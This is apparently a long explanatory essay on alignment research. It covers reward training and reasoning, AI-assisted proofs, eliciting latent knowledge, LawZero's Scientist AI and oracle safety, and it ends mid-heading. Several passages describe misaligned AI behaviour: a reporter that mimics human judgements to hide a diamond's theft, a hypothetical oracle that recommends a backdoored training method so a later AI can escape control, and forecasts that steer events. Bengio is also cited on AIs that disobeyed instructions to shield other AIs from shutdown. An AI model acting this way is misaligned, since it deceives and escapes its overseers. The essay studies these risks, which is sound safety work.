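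By the same arithmetic, longer proofs are much harder to find. If a proof needs two unusual steps and the model finds each once in 1,000 attempts, it will find both together about once in a million, so 3,000 attempts have only a 0.3% chance of producing the proof. But if the checker can confirm the first step separately, the model can find that step and then look for the second, which takes about 2,000 attempts on average. If training on the successes makes such steps more common, the model may be able to find even harder proofs, though researchers disagree about how much harder.

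### Does the training add ability?

The argument is mostly about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming and visual problems gave similar results.

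During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts steadily fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model use its more reliable methods more often and lose some that rarely worked, without giving it new ones. To check whether the base models had reached correct answers by guessing, they looked at 25 school arithmetic problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time. The model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

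*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports the same pattern, with trained models losing more solvable questions than they gained. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined a model with a billion weights at 13 points during its training on verifiable rewards. They planted mistakes in its arithmetic and trained probes to detect them from its internal state. The probes worked about equally well at every point, which suggests that the training didn't change how the model represents mistakes. But the model could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts at the start, so there was little left for it to learn. By the end it could solve 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128.

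Researchers who disagree with Yue and colleagues have mostly tested problems that the base model can't solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old video game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no solutions could exist in any training data. Their base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts. Training with a reward only for complete solutions failed, as expected when every attempt earns zero. They then started with partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

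This is hard to explain as the model using an existing method more often, unless the model used that method so rarely before that it effectively lacked it. Yue and colleagues themselves note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. A base model that needs a billion attempts can solve the problem only in the same sense that random tokens can, which is not a useful one.

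Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could identify the new methods. They first trained a small network from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". In a second stage, the network had to reduce a long string to one letter, with too little space to apply the rules one at a time, and earned a reward only for the right final letter. Before this stage, it solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

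The network had learned to combine rules, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". A comparison network that only imitated its own successful attempts learned many invalid shortcuts, because an attempt can reach the right letter despite a bad step. Reinforcement learning largely avoided this because it also made the network less likely to repeat steps that were common in failed attempts.

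Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found both patterns in one experiment. They pre-trained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length then improved success only within the first few attempts, while training on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, increased success within 128 attempts by up to 42%. The models also needed some relevant knowledge from pre-training. Reinforcement learning couldn't extend their skills to a different kind of word problem if that kind made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training examples, but 1% was enough.

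Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of problems. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on how often the base model already produces complete solutions, and on whether it can carry out the individual steps when it doesn't have to combine them. The length of training may matter too. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), training first narrows the range of solutions, but can widen it if training continues for long enough.

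The replies make a good case that reward training can build new methods out of steps a model can already perform, but they don't show it supplying a step that the model has no way to find. Some of the improvements also depended on outside help. Cai and colleagues gave each model a few worked solutions from a teacher in every round, which increased success within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Ordinary reward training reduced it by 0.5 points.

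In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), rewarding a model for how close it came to a particular string raised how often it produced that string from 0.5% to nearly 50%. This kind of reward can't be used on an unsolved problem, because someone has to know the answer to measure how close the model came. Partial credit from test cases, as in the robot puzzles, is more promising because it only requires knowing what a solution should do.

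### Two famous problems

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI model, Claude.

The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Volunteers confirmed that the new code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it. In further checks described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled and the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November,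 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

Alpöge did much more than type in a question. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied an essential step near the end. The proof also draws on published mathematics. Still, nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years.

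People have found it much easier to confirm the proof than to understand it. Rubinstein's working guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It still relied on 13 hypotheses it didn't prove, with some inputs taken from the Lean code.

The other problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given n points on a flat surface. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, so that when it is written as a power of n, the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. The model showed that the exponent can stay above 1 by a fixed amount, however many points there are.

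Nine mathematicians went through the argument and published their own proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues say in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the explanation, and the nine simplified and generalised the result. Will Sawin, for example, noticed that the construction could use a single prime where the model had used many. The exponent in their published version exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed excess.

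Perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. If so, an accurate predictor of their opinions would have answered that it was true, and sampling at a low temperature would have made that answer even more likely. The model instead wrote in its reasoning that "Number fields deserve a closer look." Number fields are extensions of the ordinary fractions. The proof needed infinite families of them, which number theorists already knew how to build. The new idea was to use increasingly complicated fields from such a family to place points on a plane. This resembles combining different people's knowledge, as described earlier, except that the result contradicted what most of those people thought.

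These two results show that language models can exceed human-level output where answers can be checked. They can't show how much ability reward training adds, because that would require giving the underlying base models the same problems, perhaps with more attempts than anyone could run.

### When the reward is approval

Now suppose no exact check exists and people review each proposal. As before, one in 1,000 is right. The reviewers approve every right proposal, but they also approve 1% of the wrong ones because those are persuasive.

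In 3,000 attempts, the reviewers will approve about three right proposals and 30 wrong ones. Only 9% of the approved proposals are right, and generating more proposals doesn't improve that share. Neither does training, because if approval earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the reward formula multiplies the probability of every approved proposal by the same factor. As β gets smaller, the model's proposals become almost certain to win approval, but 91% of them are still wrong, whereas before training the reviewers would have rejected nearly all of its mistakes.

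If only one proposal in 1,000 is right, reviewers could approve only about one in 9,000 of the wrong ones for 90% of the approved proposals to be right. Mathematicians can come close to that standard because they can check a proof line by line, which is why they accepted a disproof of something most of them had believed. An alignment proposal usually has no such proof. If its reviewers all share a mistaken assumption, they may also reject the right proposal, and the reward would then train the model to stop producing it.

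## Can a system be trained to say what is true rather than what people say?

No known training method guarantees that a system will say what is true rather than what people say. A system can learn to answer truthfully where people can check its answers, but the same training might teach it to say whatever people would believe. These two habits produce the same answers except on questions where people are mistaken. Researchers have had some success at extracting knowledge that human labels would miss. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, is meant to avoid the problem by storing people's claims separately from measurements and proofs.

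### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery that its owners don't fully understand. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate these predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they like.

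Some actions produce a video that looks good even though the diamond is missing, such as when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. People would rate this video as highly as a genuine one. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly unless its calculations represented the tampering in some way, so the network contains the information people need. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such information, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking.

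More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool them all. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system what happened. Developers could add a second output to the network, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the building and any tampering would be obvious. They would hope that the reporter also answered honestly in complicated cases.

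### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

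Here are their answers to the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | A person watching the video | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a crude picture with visible edges | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect picture | Yes | Yes | No |

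People can label the first three cases correctly, so these can go into the training data. Both reporters get them right, so the training penalty doesn't favor either one. They differ only on the perfect picture, which people would label wrongly. Developers could stage some convincing thefts and label those correctly, but only using tricks they had thought of.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people mislabel one training case in a hundred, always in predictable circumstances. A human simulator can learn to reproduce these mistakes, which brings its penalty close to zero. A direct translator that gives 99% probability to each of its answers has an average penalty of about 0.056 nats. Training then favours the human simulator, for the same reason that it favours a text predictor that repeats common errors.

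The same applies to questions about whether a training method is sound. Trainers can grade answers about methods they understand well. A direct translator and a human simulator would agree about those methods but disagree about one with a flaw that nobody has noticed.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. They had considered several ways to enlarge the training data or favour honest reporters and, for each, had found a case where it might fail.

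### What feedback alone can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. The paper calls an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if the system considers it the most probable answer. If a system is capable enough and in a position to infer the answer, it will be honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty on the training questions.

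The difficulty comes with other questions. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

They prove that a training method may produce the second kind of model even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. This holds for any method that depends only on a system's behaviour and does not favour one system over another that performs equally well. If the feedback contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.

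The theorem about perfect feedback rules out a guarantee that training will succeed, but it doesn't establish how often training would fail. In practice, training favors some networks over others that perform equally well, and direct translation may be easier to learn than a detailed model of human error. Developers could also use information from inside the network, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. Friedl and colleagues suggest this approach for future research.

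### Attempts to extract hidden knowledge

Some methods try to get a model's own view without using human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave base models a collection of claims and searched for the set of true-or-false labels that fitted together best. Their score for a set of labels is

U = α × Σ ln P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

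where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others, as it can if the labels all follow one concept that it has learned. Labelling every claim "true" would also do well on this part, so the second part subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as two different answers to the same sum that both have the label "true".

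The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that is most likely according to the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

On TruthfulQA and on solutions to school mathematics problems, this method worked about as well as training on the correct labels. In the test most relevant to ELK, the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people averaged 60%, while the model reached 80%, again as good as training on the correct labels. A model prompted with the people's labels did worse, so the method had drawn out an ability that human labels would have limited.

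A weakness of this method is that it finds whichever concept most naturally organises the examples for the model, which may not be truth. The researchers made a set of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much this matters. In one experiment, each mathematics problem had a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, models had to sort public statements by accuracy, but the statements also differed in political leaning. Most methods sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

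The researchers also used training sets with hardly any malicious code, as would be likely if most available code were safe. Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions to see whether the methods would be confident only about the mathematics. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining several methods helped only partly. On alignment questions, expert opinion may be a more prominent pattern in a model than the truth, and a method that found expert opinion would give the human simulator's answers.

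Probes of a network's internal state have similar problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained to separate plain true statements from false ones. Probes from some early layers misclassified almost every statement containing the word "not", while probes from the middle layers did much better. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), even a probe that works on many datasets may be detecting how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true.

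Researchers can test these tools more directly by training models to hide knowledge the researchers chose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to keep particular secrets, and several techniques that helped auditors uncover those secrets. As in the chess experiment, the researchers already knew the right answers, which they wouldn't for questions about alignment.

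More recent results suggest that the best models' answers to ordinary questions may leave out little of what the models believe. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "mostly not". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what a model believed about a case from many responses, then measured how much of that belief could be recovered with a single question. For the most capable models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. This is encouraging for asking models directly, but a human simulator could pass the same test, because its stated probabilities and its other responses could both follow what people believe.

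### Claims and facts in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. Its world model would generate theories to explain its data, and its inference machine would answer questions by weighing those theories. Bengio then founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), by LawZero's researchers, describes the two parts as a generator that suggests hypotheses and a neutral estimator that judges them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of the estimator, which LawZero's researchers also call the Predictor.

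The design relies on the fact that a record of who said something can be true even when the statement itself is false. Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun goes round the Earth, but it is true that he wrote it. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary text predictor would become more likely to output that claim. A system that recorded each statement along with its source would mainly learn more about the people making those statements.

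Suppose, for example, that forty papers claim a training method, M, stops models from deceiving their users, but every author tested it only on small models.

The first stage is contextualization, which converts raw text into records. The system stores each paper's claim that M works as a "communication act", a record that a named author wrote this in a certain journal on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as facts. If LawZero also has the original logs of an experiment in which a larger model trained with M deceived its users, the system can store the measurements in those logs as facts. It does not store "M works" as a fact, because it has to estimate whether that statement is true.

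LawZero has specified requirements for contextualization but not a finished algorithm, which leaves much of the difficulty unresolved. A program would have to sort an enormous body of text into facts and communication acts, even though a number in a paper is both a measurement and something an author wrote. The 2026 paper's rule is to treat doubtful records as communication acts, which is cautious but leaves fewer facts to learn from.

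In the second stage, the Predictor learns to estimate probabilities with the help of a component called the Explainer, which suggests unseen statements that might account for each record. Whenever someone has claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its suggestions. So to account for the forty papers, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that M works. It can also consider other explanations, such as that the authors all used small models.

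The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by updating starting assumptions on all the data. The following example calculates it for two theories, using invented numbers.

| | M works | M fails in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that the forty papers would praise M | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the papers | 78% | 22% |
| Chance of the deception in the logs | 0.02 | 0.30 |
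| Probability after the logs | 19% | 81% |

The papers have little effect because they would probably exist whether or not M is true. If they had been independent pieces of evidence, each of the same strength, they would have multiplied the odds in favour of M by about 11 million, and the logs would barely have changed the result. The benefit comes from recognising that the papers share a weakness, which counting expert opinions would miss.

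A user can then ask about the papers or about the world. The Predictor might give a 90% probability that a leading researcher would endorse M, and a 19% probability that M works. LawZero hopes that asking about the world would make the system act as a direct translator.

The training must also satisfy consequence-invariance, which means it may reward the Predictor for matching the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports, but never for what happens after the Predictor answers. For example, the training can't depend on whether users liked the 19% answer or whether researchers then abandoned M. Developers also can't use such outcomes to choose between saved versions of the Predictor, though they may add later events to the data for a new training run as ordinary records. The condition is meant to leave the Predictor with no reason to use its answers to influence the world.

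Finally, a guardrail checks whether the answer is safe to release. It uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of a harm the designers have named, both if the system answers and if it stays silent. If answering raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a set limit or more, the guardrail withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the increase in log-odds would be about 3.7. The answer about M would probably pass, since it warns people about a flawed method.

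Theoretical work in 2025 showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a separate safety filter with much less computing power than the model it guards can't always catch harmful requests.

### The safety theorem

Training could in principle produce a Predictor with hidden aims of its own, even if nothing rewarded it for having them. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit chosen by the designers. At every step of training,

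chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem groups randomly initialised Predictors by approximate training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share of a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the upper limit would be 100%, so the theorem would offer no protection.

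The proof is short. If the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R in every group, it is also at most C × R overall. The safety case therefore depends on C and R being small, and Bengio and colleagues argue for this informally. They think R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They think C is small because the training contains no signal about the consequences of answers, so nothing guides it towards the dangerous Predictors.

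Two further assumptions are that nobody designed the starting probabilities or the data to steer the system towards harm, and that the guardrail is adequate when it uses the exact Bayesian posterior. The second is needed because even a perfectly honest system could release many answers that are each harmless but harmful together.

The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. It measures danger by the posterior's forecasts, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. For example, if the logs about method M didn't exist, an honest Predictor would give M a 78% chance of working, and the theorem would not rule this out.

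### Would "x is true" keep its meaning?

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data would be communication acts. The Predictor would rarely see factual statements about subjects such as alignment theory, and it might learn that "x is true" means something like "reputable sources accept x". The two meanings agree on almost everything people can check, so a Predictor that learned the second would be a new form of human simulator. Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply to non-agentic designs such as Scientist AI. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote LawZero's 2026 paper.

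Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact explains more than an opinion does. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that can explain laboratory measurements, papers in several languages and the failure of a competing theory. The fact that reputable sources accept the claim would not explain the measurements. A system that has to explain all this evidence should therefore interpret the claim in its ordinary sense, that the compound has the property.

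This argument works well for facts that leave many traces. It is much weaker for a claim about how a training method would work on a superhuman AI, because no one has measured that yet. The available evidence is mostly people's opinions, which both meanings would explain about equally well.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the design, Bengio (2025) said that drift in the meaning of these unseen statements might be a hard problem. He thought researchers could check for it by comparing the system's use of language with an ordinary language model's. That could catch a large change in meaning, but an ordinary model may itself fail to distinguish truth from accepted opinion on the questions that matter most.

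Bengio sorts answers into true, false and unknown, and argues that with enough data and computing power, a confident "true" or "false" would be reliable. He doesn't claim to have solved ELK, and the system might still answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. A guardrail can handle this by blocking any action whose safety is unknown. But for alignment research, a system that answered "unknown" to every hard question would be useless, even though it was safe.

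Researchers could test much of this now. The 2026 paper suggests asking a system about a claim in both forms, checking that its answers stay the same when the claim is translated or reworded, and testing it on subjects about which it has seen few facts. It also suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data as an early experiment, although the final Predictor would start from random weights. The paper reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that LawZero was already working on the system and would evaluate each component as it went.

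### Can training get close to the target?

An exact Bayesian posterior would have to weigh every theory that anyone could express in words, mathematics or code. No computer can do this, so the Predictor would be a neural network that approximates the result. The 2025 version of the proposal relied on the training objective having a single best solution, which the network should approach as computing power increases. The 2026 paper makes the same argument, but its accuracy claims hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. The paper leaves it to later research to estimate the error with realistic amounts of both.

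The proposed remedy is caution. If an answer of 93% were known to be within 5 percentage points of the posterior, the posterior would lie between 88% and 98%, and a user could decide whether that was good enough. The system can also decline to answer when its uncertainty is large. But developers first have to measure the error, and they can do that mostly on questions they can already answer.

Even a perfect approximation would be limited by its data. Claims about values are a further problem because the system would record "Anna said that torture is wrong" as a fact about Anna, and its designers don't guarantee that it would reach the moral truth. It might therefore estimate whether a training method would make an AI follow its developers' instructions, without determining what those instructions should be.

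### Are dangerous predictors really rare?

In one example from the 2026 paper, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies for risk. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

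The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A neural network applies the same internal rules to many cases, so one bad rule could cause thousands of errors at once. If one Predictor in a million had a rule that made it underrate a whole class of psychological risks, then at least one in a million would be dangerous, which is far more than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the number is only illustrative. They also acknowledge that their estimate of rarity could be wrong if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

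Rarity at the start of training isn't enough. In his talk, Bengio gave the example of the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play will find a winning sequence with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet programs learn to win at Go because their training rewards winning. LawZero's safety case depends on its own training containing no such reward, even by accident. C is therefore more important than R, but no one can calculate either directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

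### Can an estimator produce new ideas?

An estimator assigns probabilities to statements, so it can't answer a question like "Which training method should we use?" LawZero uses the generator for such questions. The generator can propose arguments and hypotheses, including misleading ones, and the estimator then judges each of them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation expects the system to help researchers generate hypotheses in several fields, including AI safety.

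The estimator can also help to design experiments. Suppose it still gives method M a 19% chance of working, which leaves about 0.70 bits of uncertainty. A proposed test would detect deception with a probability of 2% if M works and 90% if it doesn't. The average amount that people would learn from the test is

uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty about the result once the right theory is known

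which comes to 0.84 − 0.41 = 0.43 bits. A test with the same probability of detecting deception under both theories would teach them nothing. The Predictor has no drive to run either test. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and waits. People would have to do the experiments, or build an agent to do them, which the theorem doesn't cover.

An estimator separate from the generator can filter its proposals much as a proof checker filters a model's attempted proofs, except that the estimator can be wrong. Even if it rarely errs, it could accept more bad proposals than good ones when good proposals are rarer than its errors, and the same is true of human reviewers. A well-calibrated estimator would assign lower probabilities to allow for this, but developers can check its calibration only on questions whose answers they eventually learn.

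## Is a system that only answers questions safe?

A system that can only output answers can't edit files or run experiments, but its users can, and they will act on its answers. So it could cause a lot of harm without any access to the outside world. This could happen in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Suppose a company asks which training method to use for its next model. If the system has goals of its own, it might recommend a method with a hidden back door that a later AI could use to escape control. If it has no goals, it might forecast that most companies will adopt a certain method, and the forecast itself might persuade them to adopt it. Or it might honestly recommend the method that the evidence favours, and the company might discover a flaw too late.

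### Goals behind the answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed the worst about an oracle's goals. Their hypothetical oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets the largest possible reward if it escapes. At least one of its possible answers would persuade its users to release it, so it gives that answer whatever they ask. Real systems may be nothing like this, but a design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe with a weaker or less hostile system.

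A text predictor gets no reward for escaping, but some alignment researchers suspect it could still develop goals. They argue that planning towards a goal helps with so many problems that a network might learn it as a way to predict difficult text. Others reply that developers fit predictors to past observations, so nothing in the training rewards changing the world. Such training makes hidden goals less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the Scientist AI theorem is meant to put an upper limit on their probability.

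Bengio thinks chatbots have already picked up goals from human text. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2026, he pointed to experiments in which AIs disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. The AIs that disobeyed had no obvious reward to gain, but people often protect others like themselves. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests the same explanation. It is plausible, but the models had also been trained heavily by reward, so we can't tell from the experiments where the behaviour came from.

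### How a forecast can cause a bank run

In a bank run, so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank runs out of cash. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance that a certain bank will suffer one. If the published chance is 30%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance really is 30%. If it is 99%, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance really is 99%.

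When an announced probability p proves accurate, the expected penalty is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This comes to 0.61 nats at 30% and 0.06 nats at 99%. A system that chose the answer that would score best would therefore announce 99%, and the bank would almost certainly fail. The system could do this without having a goal concerning banks, because a near-certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

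The example is a simplified version of one by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their version, after an announcement of p,

chance of a run = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The announcement proves accurate if p is 10%, 60% or 90%, because the last term is then zero. These values are fixed points, but none of them gets the best score.

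| Announced chance | Actual chance afterwards | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 nats |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 nats |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 nats |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 nats |

Raising the announced probability from 90% to 97% makes a run more likely, and the gain in predictability outweighs the small loss of accuracy. So the best-scoring forecast helps cause the run and misstates its probability.

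Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate when forecasts can influence outcomes. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. They also prove that this can't be done for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

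Another remedy is to retrain the forecaster repeatedly on whatever happened after its last forecasts, without rewarding it for influencing events. This leads to a fixed point, but not necessarily a good one. Under the formula above, a forecaster that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%.

People can't always protect themselves by ignoring a harmful forecast. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts that a share price will fall. All the shareholders would prefer the price to rise, but each is better off selling first, so they sell and the price falls. People would presumably refuse to act on a forecast of catastrophe, so a system that searched for self-fulfilling forecasts would have to find predictable futures that merely look good to its readers.

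The same thing could happen in alignment research. A forecast that an approach has only a 2% chance of success could deprive it of funding, and it would then fail for lack of money.

### Why training on past data doesn't settle the matter

A system is consequence-blind if it chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that pre-training on human text is consequence-blind, because the text already exists. For example, a model that learns from old newspapers can't cause a bank run in 1931 by predicting one.

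This doesn't prevent a model from thinking about the future. To predict a chess player's next move, it may have to consider several moves ahead. But training gives it no reason to make the future easier to predict. Suppose each training example has two parts. If the first is 0, the second is always 0 too, but if the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. A model that could choose the first part would do well to choose 0 every time. In training, however, the first part comes from the text, so predicting 0 too often only increases the penalty.

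However, a consequence-blind training process may not produce a consequence-blind model. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a model's predictions have never influenced its training data, so training doesn't reward the model for accounting for such influence. Training doesn't penalise it for doing so either, because the data contains no case in which its predictions should have influenced events but didn't. One model might forecast bank runs as though nobody would read its forecasts, while another might look for a forecast that would come true once people read it. Both would make the same predictions about the bank runs of 1931, and they might differ only when a newspaper published their forecasts.

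The training text probably also contains people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, so a model could learn how to do this. It is an open question whether a given model would do so when making a forecast, and a low training penalty can't resolve it.

Current systems are less consequence-blind than a pure text predictor. Some of their training text comes from earlier AI models, so the text no longer entirely predates the behaviour they are learning to predict. They have also been trained with rewards that depend on what an answer leads to, such as a user's approval or a completed task. Even a perfectly consequence-blind predictor would write a power-seeking character's words if the text called for them.

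### Steering with accurate predictions

A predictor could steer events without giving a wrong probability. In an example from the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a counter moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the predictor announces the probability that the step will be to the right, and any probability it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. It could announce 75% whenever the counter is to the left of a target and 25% whenever it is to the right. The counter would then drift towards the target at an average of half a step per turn, and comparing the forecasts with the results would reveal nothing wrong.

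Their formal definition of consequence-invariance is meant to exclude this. It requires a predictor to treat two futures alike if they share the same past and the predictor's starting assumptions give no reason to treat them differently. Left and right are mirror images in this example, so a pull to the right at position −1 requires an equal pull to the left at position 1. A predictor therefore can't steer the counter to position 3 from both sides, because it would need to pull right at both −1 and 1. It could still steer the counter to zero, which is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper leaves open. The condition is also hard to test by observing a system's answers.

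For questions with several self-fulfilling answers, Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary code choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, the code would find 30% and 99% and announce 30%. This is sensible, but it amounts to choosing what happens to the bank. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if developers specified which outcomes a predictor should bring about, they would effectively have built an agent. With explicit code, people can at least read the rule it follows.

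### Scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

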